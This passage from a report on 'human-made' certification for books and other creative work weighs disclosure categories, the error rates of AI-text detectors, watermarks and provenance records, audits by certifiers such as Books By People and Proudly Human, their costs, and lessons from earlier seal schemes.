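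Suppose again that readers would pay $12 for a wholly human novel and $4 for a chatbot's, and that they value mixed books in proportion to their human share. Suppose also that books are spread evenly between the two extremes and sorted into n equal categories, and that readers pay the average value for each category. Moving a book up one category then raises its price by $8/n, which is $4 with two categories and $2 with four. Adding categories therefore reduces the gain from moving a book just over a boundary.

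Finer categories, however, increase the gain from outright lies, such as generating a whole novel and claiming the top category. With n categories, the difference in price between the bottom and top is $8 × (n − 1)/n, which is $4 with two categories and $6 with four.

Finer categories suit a scheme that can catch gross lies, because authors are then tempted only to misstate a book's category slightly. In an unchecked scheme, gross lies are the bigger danger, so two or three categories are probably better. Having fewer boundaries also gives honest authors fewer chances to misread them, which matters when experienced editors can't agree on where a boundary falls.

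Kelly and colleagues propose that journals ask itemised questions, which would remove much of the incentive to cluster around category boundaries, provided nobody combines the answers into a grade. The novelist in the example would tick "yes" for both the outline and the rewritten sentences. There would be no overall threshold to aim for, but readers would have to decide how much each answer mattered.

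## Can detectors and provenance records verify a declaration?

Someone who doubts a "human-made" seal can run the work through a detector, which looks for signs of AI in the words, picture or sound. The file may also carry a provenance record, which is attached data or a hidden signal that records its origin. Both tools have improved a great deal, but neither measures exactly what the seal is meant to guarantee.

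### What does a detector estimate?

Text detectors are usually trained on many examples of human and AI writing. They score a new text by how closely it resembles the AI examples, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict. Schnell's *Who Wrote This?* (2026) points out that a result of "98% AI-generated" may be the share of sentences that look AI-like, or a raw score rescaled to look like a probability. Readers may mistake either one for a 98% chance that a chatbot wrote the text.

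The AI conference NeurIPS used the AI detector Pangram on its own submissions. According to NeurIPS (2026), Pangram splits a document into passages of about 250 to 350 words and reports the percentage it classifies as AI-generated. A score of 100% means that every passage looked at least partly AI-generated, not that AI wrote every word.

No detector can be perfect if people and chatbots sometimes produce the same text. Suppose half of all texts come from people and half from AI. Schnell shows that the best possible detector is then wrong at a rate of

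½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if people and AI produce every text equally often and 1 if they never produce the same one. At a TV of 0.98, even a perfectly designed detector gets 1% of texts wrong. A longer text can only help, so a whole novel should be easier to judge than a paragraph. A chatbot that writes more like a person makes the job harder.

### How often are detectors wrong?

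Text from before ChatGPT is the best test of how often detectors wrongly flag human writing, because a chatbot almost certainly didn't write it. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) used 1,992 passages from novels, news, blogs, reviews and résumés. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI used 495 passages by well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used 306 research abstracts from 2013 to 2015. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports a test of Pangram on 5,000 human-written abstracts. The table gives the share of human texts that each of three commercial detectors wrongly flagged.

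| Tested by | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas, by genre | 0–0.8% | 0–2.4% | 0–2.2% |
| Epoch AI | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Karr and colleagues | 0% | 0% | Not tested |
| *Large Language Model Turnover* | 0.02% | Not tested | Not tested |

Jabarian and Imas set each detector's threshold using the same passages they tested it on, which makes the results look better than they should. Zero false positives in 495 passages is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. Still, the best detectors clearly seldom mistake older human-written English prose for AI text. Originality.ai did worst on fiction, which matters most for book seals, wrongly flagging 16 of Epoch AI's 165 fiction passages, or 10%.

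The detectors also missed at most 1% of the AI text that Epoch AI generated from a simple prompt. When Epoch AI asked chatbots to imitate a particular author, the detectors missed between 10% and 18%. Most of these misses were in scientific writing. For fiction, Pangram missed 1% of the imitations, GPTZero 2% and Originality.ai 5%. A publisher could therefore expect a good detector to catch an AI-generated novel submitted without further work.

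People who want to evade detection can also use rewriting tools. Karr and colleagues put AI-written abstracts through a commercial one, after which Pangram and GPTZero each missed more than 96% of them. Jabarian and Imas had found in 2025 that Pangram remained effective against a different rewriting tool. Results depend on the versions of the detector and the rewriting tool, and both change often. Detectors therefore mainly catch careless cheats, much as the hidden instruction at ICML did.

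### Does language background matter?

In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 human-written English essays by non-native speakers. On average the detectors flagged 61.3% of them as AI-generated. After the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%. Several early detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language often choose common words.

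The leading commercial detectors seem to have largely fixed this problem for English. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, analysed 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. GPTZero flagged almost no essays written before ChatGPT, and its false positive rate was no higher for international applicants or for those who had to take an English test.

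The same study is also a large test of signed declarations. Since 2023 the programme had made every applicant sign a statement that they had not used generative AI. In the 2025 cycle, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants as mainly AI-written. The researchers counted only high-confidence verdicts, and Pangram gave similar results. The programme didn't screen essays with a detector, so applicants had little reason to fear exposure.

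Free detectors vary much more. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 of them on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers had written before ChatGPT. The false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. After a human professional edited the manuscripts, one detector's false positive rate fell from 16.7% to 7.6%, while another's rose from 25.2% to 31.6%. One of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts, and the study didn't include any commercial detectors.

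Detection results on English text don't carry over reliably to other kinds of text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that a freely available Pangram model, set to a threshold that should have produced 1% false positives, produced 4.5% on English-only web pages and 28.5% on bilingual ones, apparently because website templates triggered it. Pangram's documentation for version 4.1 also excludes AI translations from the software's scope, according to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), so a publisher couldn't rely on that version to check whether a translator had used AI.

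### Can software measure AI editing?

Much undeclared AI use is polishing, and detectors treat polished text inconsistently. When Karr and colleagues had a chatbot polish human-written abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% of the older abstracts and GPTZero flagged 38%. In the *Large Language Model Turnover* test, Pangram classed between 26.5% and 45.2% of AI-rewritten abstracts as fully human, depending on the field. That share also varied with the version of the chatbot.

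Whether the flags are errors depends on the rule being enforced. A journal that lets authors polish their prose with AI would accuse innocent people if it relied on these flags. The Authors Guild bars AI from rewriting full sentences, so under its rule most of the flags would be correct, and the main problem would be the abstracts the detector missed.

Some researchers now try to measure how much AI has changed a text. In *EditLens* (2025), Thai, Emi and colleagues, most of whom work for Pangram, had AI edit human texts and measured how far each edited version had moved from the original. They checked these measurements against human judgement, then trained a model to predict the distance from the edited version alone, since an investigator seldom has the original. When the model sorted texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated, it scored 90.4% on a measure that combines misses and false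 alarms, according to Papernotes' *EditLens*.

A single percentage can hide important differences. *MixDetect* (2026) describes software that scores each word and calculates the amount of AI editing as its scope (how much of the text AI touched) times its intensity (how heavily). A novel scores 0.10 if AI half-rewrote one-fifth of it, or if AI lightly edited half of it, at an intensity of 0.2. MixDetect's totals correlate with those of EditLens at 0.91 to 0.94, though the two programs could share the same mistakes.

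Light AI editing may always be hard to detect. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, compared 14 features of style, such as variety of vocabulary. AI-generated text differed from human text in the same few ways across eight AI models and five kinds of writing. AI-edited text differed in other, weaker ways. Amazon's rule is also hard to check because it depends on whether a person or AI wrote the first draft. *Beyond the Final Actor* (2026) describes early software that tries to identify the drafter and the editor separately.

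### How many flags are right?

When few labels are false, most of a detector's accusations can be wrong even if its false positive rate is low. Suppose 10,000 works are labeled human-made, 100 of those labels are false, and a detector catches 80 of them. It will also flag some of the 9,900 honestly labeled works. The table shows how many at several false positive rates, and how the result changes if 1,000 labels are false and the detector catches 800.

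| False positive rate | Honest works flagged (100 false labels) | Share of flags that are right (100 false labels) | Share of flags that are right (1,000 false labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% (Pangram on 5,000 abstracts) | 2 | 98% | Over 99% |
| 0.22% (cancer journals) | 22 | 78% | 98% |
| 2% | 198 | 29% | 82% |
| 10% (Originality.ai on Epoch AI's fiction) | 990 | 7% | 47% |

If a detector wrongly flags 0.22% of human-written books, a flag is good evidence of a false label, but about 22 of every 10,000 honest authors will still be flagged. At 2%, most flagged authors are honest unless false labels are common. Nobody knows how many human-made seals are false, so the probability that a flagged book's seal is false can't be calculated exactly.

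Longer books are also more likely to be wrongly flagged. An 80,000-word novel contains about 267 passages of 300 words. If a detector wrongly flags 0.22% of passages, and its errors fall at random, about 44% of novels written without AI will have at least one flagged passage. A scheme therefore shouldn't reject a book over one passage. It could instead consider the share of passages flagged, or require two detectors to agree. Requiring agreement would miss more undeclared AI use. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), GPTZero agreed with Pangram on only 392 of the 500 newspaper articles that Pangram had flagged.

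### The cancer journals and the Authors Guild

Evanko and Di Natale, who studied the cancer journals, concluded that software can detect AI text "with virtually no false positives", but the Authors Guild says it knows of no "truly reliable" test. Both base their claims on results from running detectors on writing that predates ChatGPT.

The journals' figure comes from one detector and more than 18,000 abstracts in one field. Evanko and Di Natale wanted to count AI use, so a few errors hardly affected their result. They also couldn't tell whether AI had generated, translated or edited a text, which a certifier would need to know.

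The Guild tested five detectors on ten of its own articles for *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?* (2026). Pangram scored every article 0% AI, Originality.ai never went above 1%, and Grammarly never went above 9%. ZeroGPT scored a congratulatory notice to the novelist Louise Erdrich 76%, and Sidekicker.ai scored all ten articles 71% or more. The Guild concluded that most detectors are unreliable, but its results better support choosing a detector carefully.

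The Guild's stronger argument is that a false flag can lose an author a contract. It says publishers should never cancel a book because of a detector alone. In 2026 readers found that Pangram rated Jamir Nazir's story "The Serpent in the Grove", a winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, as 100% AI-generated. The prize's organisers and the magazine *Granta*, which published the story, stood by it and noted that detectors are imperfect.

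Both sides also rely on old writing, which may be a poor guide to new writing. Pangram flagged none of Karr and colleagues' abstracts from 2013 to 2015 but 14.9% of those from 2023 to 2025, and nobody knows how many of the recent authors had used AI. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found that general-purpose AI models make very accurate detectors, with false positive rates near zero, but that those rates rise on newer text.

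Buyers can't easily check a detector's accuracy either, so its seller's claims need policing too. In April 2025 the FTC brought a case against Workado, which had advertised its AI detector as 98% accurate. The FTC said independent testing found it 53% accurate on general-purpose text, little better than chance, because Workado had built it around academic writing. The settlement barred Workado from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence.

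### A conference that checked its authors' declarations

The NeurIPS conference went much further than the Guild. Its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, required people to do substantially all the writing and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes. Authors had to state how they had used AI and attest that they had followed the rule. The organisers then ran Pangram on all 969 submissions.

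With Pangram's usual settings, 28% of the papers scored 100%. The organisers worried that one AI-written sentence could get a whole passage flagged, so they switched to passages of about 100 words, which cut the share of papers scoring at least 90% from 43% to 13%. They also ran the software on 159 papers from a 2022 conference, and none reached 50%. Finally, they tested it on ten short passages that they had edited with AI in different ways, and it flagged none of the copy-edited ones. Karr and colleagues' rewritten abstracts were flagged more often, probably because their chatbot was told to improve the prose as a whole.

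The organisers rejected 178 papers (18.4%) without appeal. For another 123 (12.7%), they asked authors to show through version histories that their use of AI had complied.

Papers that scored between 50% and 80% were normally safe from rejection if their authors had admitted using AI, but the organisers rejected 22 papers that scored at least 50% and whose authors had denied AI use or declared nothing. Authors who had used AI therefore risked less by admitting it than by denying it, an incentive that unchecked declarations don't provide.

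The weak point is that the highest scorers could not appeal. The 2022 comparison doesn't rule out a false positive rate of up to about 2%, or as many as 19 of the 969 papers. The stricter thresholds and Pangram's record elsewhere suggest a much smaller number, but an honest author among the 178 had no chance to show their drafts.

### Rules about work, tests of words

Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*, argue that greater accuracy can't solve the basic problem, because rules on AI govern how someone worked and a detector examines only the finished text. They compare two peer reviewers. One writes a full assessment and asks a chatbot to correct the English, which most conferences allow. The other breaks the rules by pasting a confidential manuscript into a public chatbot, but writes every word of the review personally. A detector will rate the first review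 as more likely to be AI-written than the second.

One proposal is for conferences and journals to start from their rules on AI use. An investigator would compare the hypotheses that the author worked in a permitted way or a prohibited way, weighing the text alongside other evidence. The report would give a probability or a test result, state which kinds of text the method was calibrated on, and allow "insufficient evidence" as an answer. The institution would decide beforehand what rate of false accusations it could accept. Authors could contest a finding, and imposing a penalty would require stronger evidence than asking for clarification.

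Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia describe four levels of evidence, each leaving less to guesswork: the text alone, the text with an itemised declaration, those two with records from approved tools, and a nearly complete record of the work. NeurIPS, for example, restricts reviewers in its main programme to an AI tool that it supplies, so it can log their use of that tool without monitoring their computers, but it cannot see whether they use any other tool. Fuller records expose confidential material and people's private thinking, and Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia accept that some evidence would be too invasive to collect.

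Their argument is stronger for some labels than for others. They concede that an ordinary detector tests for the right thing when the rule is "no AI-generated content". A strict human-made seal comes close to that rule, so a detector is a fairly suitable check on whether a chatbot wrote a book's sentences. It is a poor check on disclosure tiers, and it can't enforce the Guild's wish that authors keep AI out of their plots.

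### Pictures and music

Detectors for other media can also score very well on tests that resemble their training data. Researchers at the music service Deezer reported in 2025 that their detector for AI music was 99.8% accurate. They warned that it could fail after simple changes to the audio, or on music from generators that were not in its training data.

Nuria Chandra and colleagues (2025) ran freely available detectors on deepfakes that had circulated on social media in 2024. On a standard measure of accuracy, the detectors scored 45% lower on images, 48% lower on audio and 50% lower on video than they had on older test collections. Commercial detectors did better, though not as well as human forensic analysts. A photographer whose work a detector has flagged can at least produce the original camera file, but few novelists have evidence of that kind.

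### Signed histories and watermarks

A provenance record notes a file's origin when the file is made, so nobody has to guess it later. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and Google. A camera or program that follows the standard writes a statement into the file, such as "this camera took the picture" or "an AI tool generated this image". It adds a code calculated from the file's contents, which stops matching if anyone alters them, and signs both the statement and the code with a secret key. Anyone can then check that the holder of the key made the statement and that nobody has changed the file since.

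The signature on a provenance record doesn't guarantee that the record is true. In September 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates behind its signed photographs after a user showed that one of its cameras could be made to sign a picture it hadn't taken. Records also get lost easily, since a screenshot doesn't copy them and many websites strip them from uploads.

A watermark is harder to remove because it is part of the content. Google's SynthID puts one into the pictures, sound, video and text that its AI tools produce. When a chatbot writes text, it often has several suitable next words, and a secret key can tilt the choice between them. In a simplified version, the key marks half of all words as favoured. A 400-word human text will contain about 200 favoured words by chance. If a watermarked text contains 240, fewer than one in 20,000 human texts would reach that number. In a 50-word text,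 the same tilt gives 30 favoured words instead of 25, and about one human text in ten would match it. Text watermarks are therefore weak on short passages, and thorough rewriting or translation can erase them.

Detectors and provenance records can provide strong evidence that somebody used a particular AI tool, but they can't show that nobody used any. Suppose that 30 of every 100 pictures are AI-made and that 60% of those carry a watermark that a checker can read. The checker will find no watermark in 82 pictures, and 12 of those will be AI-made. Finding no watermark therefore lowers the chance that a picture is AI-made from 30% to about 15%, which is too little to support a human-made label. The EU's marking rule should make a missing watermark more informative, but people can run some AI models on their own computers and leave out the mark.

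Signed records can help honest photographers more directly, because a camera can sign a record of the picture it took. They help writers much less, because a word processor could sign a record that somebody typed a chapter but couldn't detect whether the typist was copying from a chatbot.

### Do platforms use the records?

Provenance records and watermarks are best suited to checking whether uploaders have disclosed AI use, because a platform can look for them automatically, and several large platforms have promised to do so. In 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted more than 500 AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled only about 30% of them.

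*The Washington Post* ran a smaller test in October 2025. Its reporters made a fake video with OpenAI's Sora, which attaches a C2PA record, and uploaded it to eight platforms. Only YouTube gave viewers any sign that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would look. The uploaded file already contained the evidence, so better technology wouldn't have changed the result. The model by Wu and colleagues suggests that a platform that earns money from popular AI videos may be reluctant to label them.

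## What would an independent audit of AI use examine, and what would it cost?

An audit of a book examines how the author worked as well as the finished text. Two firms, Books By People in Britain and Proudly Human in Australia, sell certification that books are human-written, but they gather quite different amounts of evidence.

### Books By People

Books By People has changed its method once. When it launched in October 2025, it certified whole publishers. It reviewed sample titles and editorial practices, then let the publisher use its stamp, according to Publishers Weekly. Four independent British publishers joined at the start. An adviser to the firm explained in *Books by people vs books by AI* (2025) that the process relied partly on publishers wanting to protect their reputations, backed by regular spot checks.

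Books By People now reviews each title. A publisher answers a questionnaire about its AI policies, becomes a member and registers its books. The firm then does what it calls a "short review" of the author's account of writing the book, the manuscript's history and a "signature analysis". It also interviews the publisher and examines copyright agreements, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Lanserer merkeordning for KI-fri litteratur*. A book that passes gets the mark and an entry in a public directory, which readers can reach through a QR code.

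Rare Book Monthly reports that the firm counts a book as human-written only if the structure, voice and character development come from the author and AI helped with nothing beyond spelling or formatting. A novelist who took a plot from a chatbot and typed every word would fail this test, but could arguably sign the Authors Guild's warranty. The review might not catch that novelist, because a manuscript's history shows how the text developed but not where the ideas came from.

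It is unclear how signature analysis differs from ordinary AI detection. Co-founder Esme Dennys told Publishers Weekly that the firm had rejected detection software because it was too easy to deceive and made mistakes. But the adviser said the firm's text analysis looks for "AI weirdness" and the subtler traits of human writing, which is roughly what a detector does. The adviser also reported that *A Tale of Two Cities* had passed the prototype, but software that approved every book would have passed it too. A useful test would have to include novels written by AI.

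The UK's Intellectual Property Office has registered the firm's mark, according to 蕃新聞's *買書還要驗明正身？* (2026), a Taiwanese news report based on an article in *WIRED*. Registration is not evidence that the firm applies its rules well.

### Proudly Human

Schwartz (2026), in *My Certified Organic, Biodynamic, Wildcrafted, Cold-pressed, Unfiltered Novel*, describes a visit to Proudly Human's office in Melbourne. An author pays $99, declares that they used AI only for tasks such as research and checking grammar, and uploads the manuscript. The firm's software analyses it and approves or rejects it, and a rejected author can appeal. Alan Finkel, the firm's founder, and Trevor Woods, its first chief executive, are confident that their method is right 99% of the time. They keep the method secret to stop people gaming it.

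Finkel offered one test as evidence. A philosopher submitted his own essay and one on the same topic by Claude, which he had carefully trained to imitate him, and the firm spotted the imitation. But a system that guessed at random would classify both texts correctly one time in four. To support a claim of 99% accuracy, the firm would need to classify about 300 texts correctly in a row.

Finkel compares his service to organic certification, but the basic check Schwartz describes is a signed declaration plus software. An organic certifier also examines the farm's records and sends an inspector. It is reasonable for the firm to keep its software's settings secret, since a cheat could use them to adjust a text until it passed. Keeping test results secret would be less reasonable, since the firm could publish them without helping anyone cheat.

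### Other services and their results

Some other services that promise verification check even less or are less independent. Winston AI tells website owners that certification for its *HUMN-1 Certification badge* takes only a few minutes. Master Book Builders, a publishing service, vouches for its own clients' books because it works with the authors throughout. That gives it much better evidence than a stranger would have, but those clients also pay it for other services. Its label also allows AI outlining, which Books By People's definition seems to rule out.

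The audited schemes are still small. 蕃新聞 reports that five publishers had joined Books By People by October 2026, and that the first books with the registered mark were due by the end of the year. Publishers Weekly had said that a novel, *Telenovela*, would carry the firm's earlier stamp in November 2025. The Society of Authors' unchecked scheme registered more than 2,000 books in its first six months, by Dillon's count. Proudly Human's clients include the training company Manager Tools, which had its podcasts, training and books certified, according to Proudly Human (2026), and *Maps of Hope*, a book published in collaboration with a Vatican department, according to Australian Catholic University.

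Neither firm appears to have published how many works it has refused or how many certificates it has withdrawn. A certifier that has never refused a book may have honest clients or a weak test, and outsiders can't tell which. Someone could test the certifiers by submitting AI-written novels with invented drafts and counting how many pass, much as investigators tested Energy Star by applying for its label for a petrol-powered alarm clock, which they got.

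### How good is the evidence?

Auditors need process evidence because even good text analysis misses some AI writing. The Reuters Institute notes that the detector Pangram can miss text from base models, which are language models that have not had the usual final stage of training. Each kind of process evidence also has weaknesses.

| Evidence | What it can show | How a cheat could fake it | Cost to an honest author |
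|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts | How the plot and sentences changed | Ask a chatbot for rougher versions of the finished text | Exposes abandoned work |
| Version history | When text appeared, and whether someone typed or pasted it | Retype the chatbot's text, or use software that types it | Reveals working hours and deleted notes |
| Recorded writing sessions | What happened on the author's screen | Copy from a phone or a second computer | Months of surveillance |
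| Interview | Whether the author knows the book and can explain its choices | Study the book beforehand | An hour or two, and some stress |
| Contracts | Who promised what to whom | Hard, because the other party has a copy | Reveals payment terms |

Drafts from the author's computer are probably the easiest to fake. A chatbot can turn a polished chapter into a clumsy one in seconds, and the author can change the dates on the files. Drafts that somebody else received at the time are much stronger evidence. If an editor has 14 months of emails with chapters attached, a cheat would have had to plan the deception from the start or persuade the editor to join in. An auditor should ask the editor for the drafts. Energy Star officials caught the fake fan in a similar way, by asking the trade body that had supposedly tested it.

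Retyping an 80,000-word novel at 40 words a minute to fake its version history takes about 33 hours. Few people would do that to earn the small price premium a label brings, but software that types at a human pace, with pauses and corrections, can do it with almost no human work. Checking version histories therefore mainly catches people who paste in a chatbot's text without thinking about an audit, which is still worth doing.

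An interview is harder to automate, because the author has to answer in person. The interviewer could ask why a minor character disappears halfway through, or which chapter was hardest to write. Someone publishing 30 generated novels a year would struggle to prepare for 30 interviews. But an interview would seldom expose a novelist who wrote the book and then had a chatbot rewrite a fifth of the sentences, because that person knows the story well. An honest author may also have forgotten a lot about a book finished three years ago.

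For music, the equivalent of drafts would be the separate recordings of each voice and instrument, along with the studio's project files. Some AI music generators can now supply separate tracks too, so an auditor would also want to speak to the musicians or hear them play. *Really you made this without AI prove it* (2026), an article from The Verge, reports that Proudly Human's scheme is meant to cover music and visual art as well as text. It also reports at least 12 competing labels and describes the checks behind services such as Proudly Human as questionable.

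### What would a thorough audit cost?

Proudly Human's $99 can't pay for much human reading. Someone reading 250 words a minute needs over five hours to read an 80,000-word novel once, which costs $160 at $30 an hour, before overheads. Reading three drafts and holding a one-hour interview would take 17 hours and cost about $510. An auditor could save time by using software to compare the drafts and reading only the passages that appeared suddenly, but the audit would then depend more on the software.

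Books By People charges an annual fee based on the number of titles a publisher brings out each year. Its *Become a Certified Publisher* says applying is free but gives prices only on enquiry, so outsiders can't compare the fee with the work involved.

Suppose a book earns its author $3,000 a year and a label raises this by 5%, or $150. A $500 audit would take more than three years to pay for itself, and most books don't sell steadily for that long. If earnings halved every year, the book would earn $6,000 in all and the label would add $300, so the audit would never pay for itself. The table shows how much a book must earn over its lifetime for the label to cover its cost.

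| Cost per title | Earnings needed at a 5% premium | Earnings needed at a 1% premium |
|---|---|---|
| $10 (Authors Guild declaration for non-members) | $200 | $1,000 |
| $20 (share of a publisher-wide audit) | $400 | $2,000 |
| $99 (Proudly Human) | $1,980 | $9,900 |
| $500 (drafts and interview) | $10,000 | $50,000 |

The median author in the Authors Guild's survey earned about $2,000 from books in a year. A 5% premium from a label would earn that author an extra $100, or $1 after Proudly Human's fee, without counting the time spent applying.

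The publisher has a better reason than the author to pay for an audit. If the author's $3,000 is a 10% royalty on the cover price, shoppers spent $30,000. If shops kept half, the publisher received $15,000 and had $12,000 left after paying the author. A 5% rise in sales would bring the publisher another $600 before printing and other costs, about enough to cover a $500 audit. If the author pays for the audit alone, most of the revenue from any extra sales still goes to the publisher and the shops.

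### Certifying a publisher or a title

A publisher with 25 new titles a year could pay $500 for one audit, which works out to $20 a title. But the auditor would then examine only one book properly, and any particular false label would have a 96% chance of going undetected that year.

Sampling can still deter a dishonest publisher if a publisher caught with one false title loses the label on its whole list. Suppose the label is worth $150 a year on each of the 25 books. A publisher that adds one false title gains $150 and risks losing $3,750. If the auditor checks one book at random, the chance of exposure is 4% and the expected loss is $150, so the publisher breaks even. If the auditor checks two, the expected loss is $300, and lying loses money. The length of the list makes no difference, because each extra title lowers the chance of exposure and raises the potential loss in the same proportion.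 If an audit caught only half of the false titles it checked, the auditor would have to check at least three books to make lying unprofitable.

An author who deceives the publisher has only an 8% chance of being exposed by the two-book sample, and doesn't own the rest of the list. Publisher-wide certification therefore deters authors only if the publisher, which has a lot to lose, checks them itself. Editors are well placed to do this because they already see drafts. Collective punishment also means that 24 honest novelists could lose their label because of one dishonest one.

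Certifying individual titles, as Books By People now does, avoids that unfairness and gives readers information about the specific book. It costs more because every book needs its own review, which may be why the firm keeps the review short. A group of publishers could share the expense. Entangled Text reports that Belgian publishers are considering their own no-AI mark.

### Would buyers pay the extra 5%?

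Most respondents in the *Struggle Premium* survey said they would pay more for human work, but Abel and Johnson's readers didn't pay more when real money and time were at stake. The Kickstarter study involved real spending, but it measured how much funding projects lost by admitting AI use, so it doesn't show that a human-made seal would raise sales by 5%.

Certifiers could fill this gap with sales figures, but none appears to have published any. Winston AI offers customer testimonials instead. Comparing books with and without a seal would tell publishers little, because successful authors may be more likely to apply. Even if a publisher assigned the seal at random, a 5% effect would be hard to detect because sales differ so much between books. If sales typically vary by a factor of nearly three, a reliable test would need more than 6,000 books with the seal and as many without. An online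 shop could measure the effect much more cheaply by showing some shoppers the seal on a book's page and hiding it from others.

Businesses may pay the premium before readers do. Organic certificates became essential for American farmers when grain traders and food processors began to demand them. Books By People lets publishers include a book's certification in the data they send to retailers, so a large shop could offer a filter for certified books. A publisher whose titles disappeared under that filter might then be willing to pay $500 for certification.

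An audit could also protect an author against a false accusation. If an accusation would cost an author a $5,000 contract and a $500 audit would prevent that loss, the audit is worth buying when the chance of being accused is above 10%. The chance is surely much lower for most authors, and keeping good records costs less than an audit. The novelist Kathryn O'Connor Mertens has denied using AI to write *Wild Horse Country* and says she has drafts, handwritten notes and research to prove it, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*. Someone in her position needs an examiner both sides trust, but only after the accusation. An agent or publisher may still drop the book before the examiner finishes.

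### Who is left out?

Books By People works through publishers, so authors who publish their own books can't apply for its mark directly. These authors need a mark most, since readers have no publisher's reputation to go by. Proudly Human is open to individual authors, but its $99 fee is a large part of what a typical self-published book earns.

Some honest authors lack evidence of how they wrote a text. They may write in a single file and overwrite it every day, or lose years of drafts when a laptop breaks. Dictated text may appear in a version history in large blocks, which can look like pasting. A thorough auditor would accept other evidence, such as an interview or an editor's testimony, but each exception adds to the cost of the audit.

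Some authors could prove their declarations but would prefer not to. A memoirist's early drafts may name people whom the published book protects, and a journalist's notes may identify a source. Even if the auditor promised confidentiality, the author would be handing sensitive files to a small company that hackers could attack. John Degen has kept his drafts and won't show them, so an audited scheme would exclude him even if he is honest.

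## When does audited certification do better than self-declaration?

Audits cost money and shut out some honest authors, so they are worth having only if they make labels much more accurate. Nobody appears to have compared audited and self-declared human-made labels directly. But researchers have observed both systems in other markets, and one experiment measured the effect of changing who hired the auditors.

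### Baseball cards graded by their sellers

A baseball card's value depends heavily on its condition, which collectors grade on a ten-point scale. A seller can pay an independent company $6 to $20 to grade a card and seal it in plastic, or can just describe it online as a 10. Jin and Kato (2005), in *Price, Quality and Reputation*, tracked 1,124 eBay auctions of five well-known cards in 2001. Among cards without a professional grade, buyers paid about 33% more when the seller claimed a 9, and 51% more when the seller claimed a 10, than when the seller claimed something lower.

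Jin and Kato then paid for 107 of these ungraded cards, about half from sellers who made the boldest claims and half from sellers who made modest claims or none, and sent the cards to a professional grader. The genuine cards had an average grade of 7.30 in the bold group and 7.37 in the modest group, so bolder claims did not indicate better condition. Eleven purchases were frauds, in which the card was counterfeit or never arrived, and nine of those came from the bold group.

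Most of the sellers who made bold claims can hardly have believed them. In May 2001, a Ken Griffey Jr. card professionally graded 10 sold for about $1,450, while an ungraded one that its seller called a 10 sold for $94 on average. A card professionally graded 8 was worth about $60, so a seller who thought the card had even a 5% chance of a 10 would have done better to pay for grading. By Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning, buyers should have taken a missing grade as a sign of lower quality. Experienced buyers tended to stick to graded cards, but enough others paid for empty claims to keep them profitable. Even if a cheap and reliable audit of novels existed, unaudited seals would probably still impress some readers.

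eBay sales also give an idea of what a seller's name is worth. One fraudulent seller completed seven sales to earn good feedback, waited for eBay to delete the details, cheated buyers in 25 of the next 27 auctions and abandoned the account. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) reports an experiment in which an established dealer sold matched lots of old postcards under his usual name and under new ones. Buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more when he used his usual name.

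If an established name were worth the same 8.1% on baseball cards, a seller would gain as much from falsely claiming a grade of 10 on one card as from having the name on six. If exposure were certain, the seller would have to expect at least seven more sales for honesty to be more profitable. At a 10% chance of exposure, the seller would have to expect more than 60, and few novelists publish that many books under one name.

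### A privacy seal that attracted the wrong websites

TRUSTe sold a seal to websites that met its privacy rules, and relied mostly on the sites' self-assessments. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) examined about half a million popular sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested sites for junk mail, unwanted programs and other dangers. By its tests, 5.4% of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without one.

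Edelman shows that a seal should raise a buyer's trust only if trustworthy sellers are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. But 0.38% of untrustworthy sites held the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.17% of trustworthy sites. Sites that users already trusted had less to gain from buying it. For the same reason, an author suspected of using a chatbot may want a "human-made" seal more than an author nobody suspects.

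Edelman's study calls for some caution because he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and SiteAdvisor's tests penalised some things that TRUSTe's rules allowed, such as sending hundreds of emails a week. TRUSTe (2006) replied to an early version of the study that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to make changes first. But TRUSTe had revoked only two certificates in ten years, and it concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything. In 2014 it settled FTC charges that it had skipped its yearly recheck of certified sites more than 1,000 times.

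A rival seal, BBBOnLine, examined applicants more closely and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau. Only three of its 287 sites (1%) failed SiteAdvisor's tests, though with so few sites the difference from uncertified ones could be due to chance. The two seals cost about the same, up to $7,000 or $8,000 a year, but BBBOnLine built up a backlog of applicants, attracted few members and eventually stopped accepting new ones. If shoppers can't tell a strict seal from a lax one, producers have little reason to go through the stricter review.

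### Who pays the tester?

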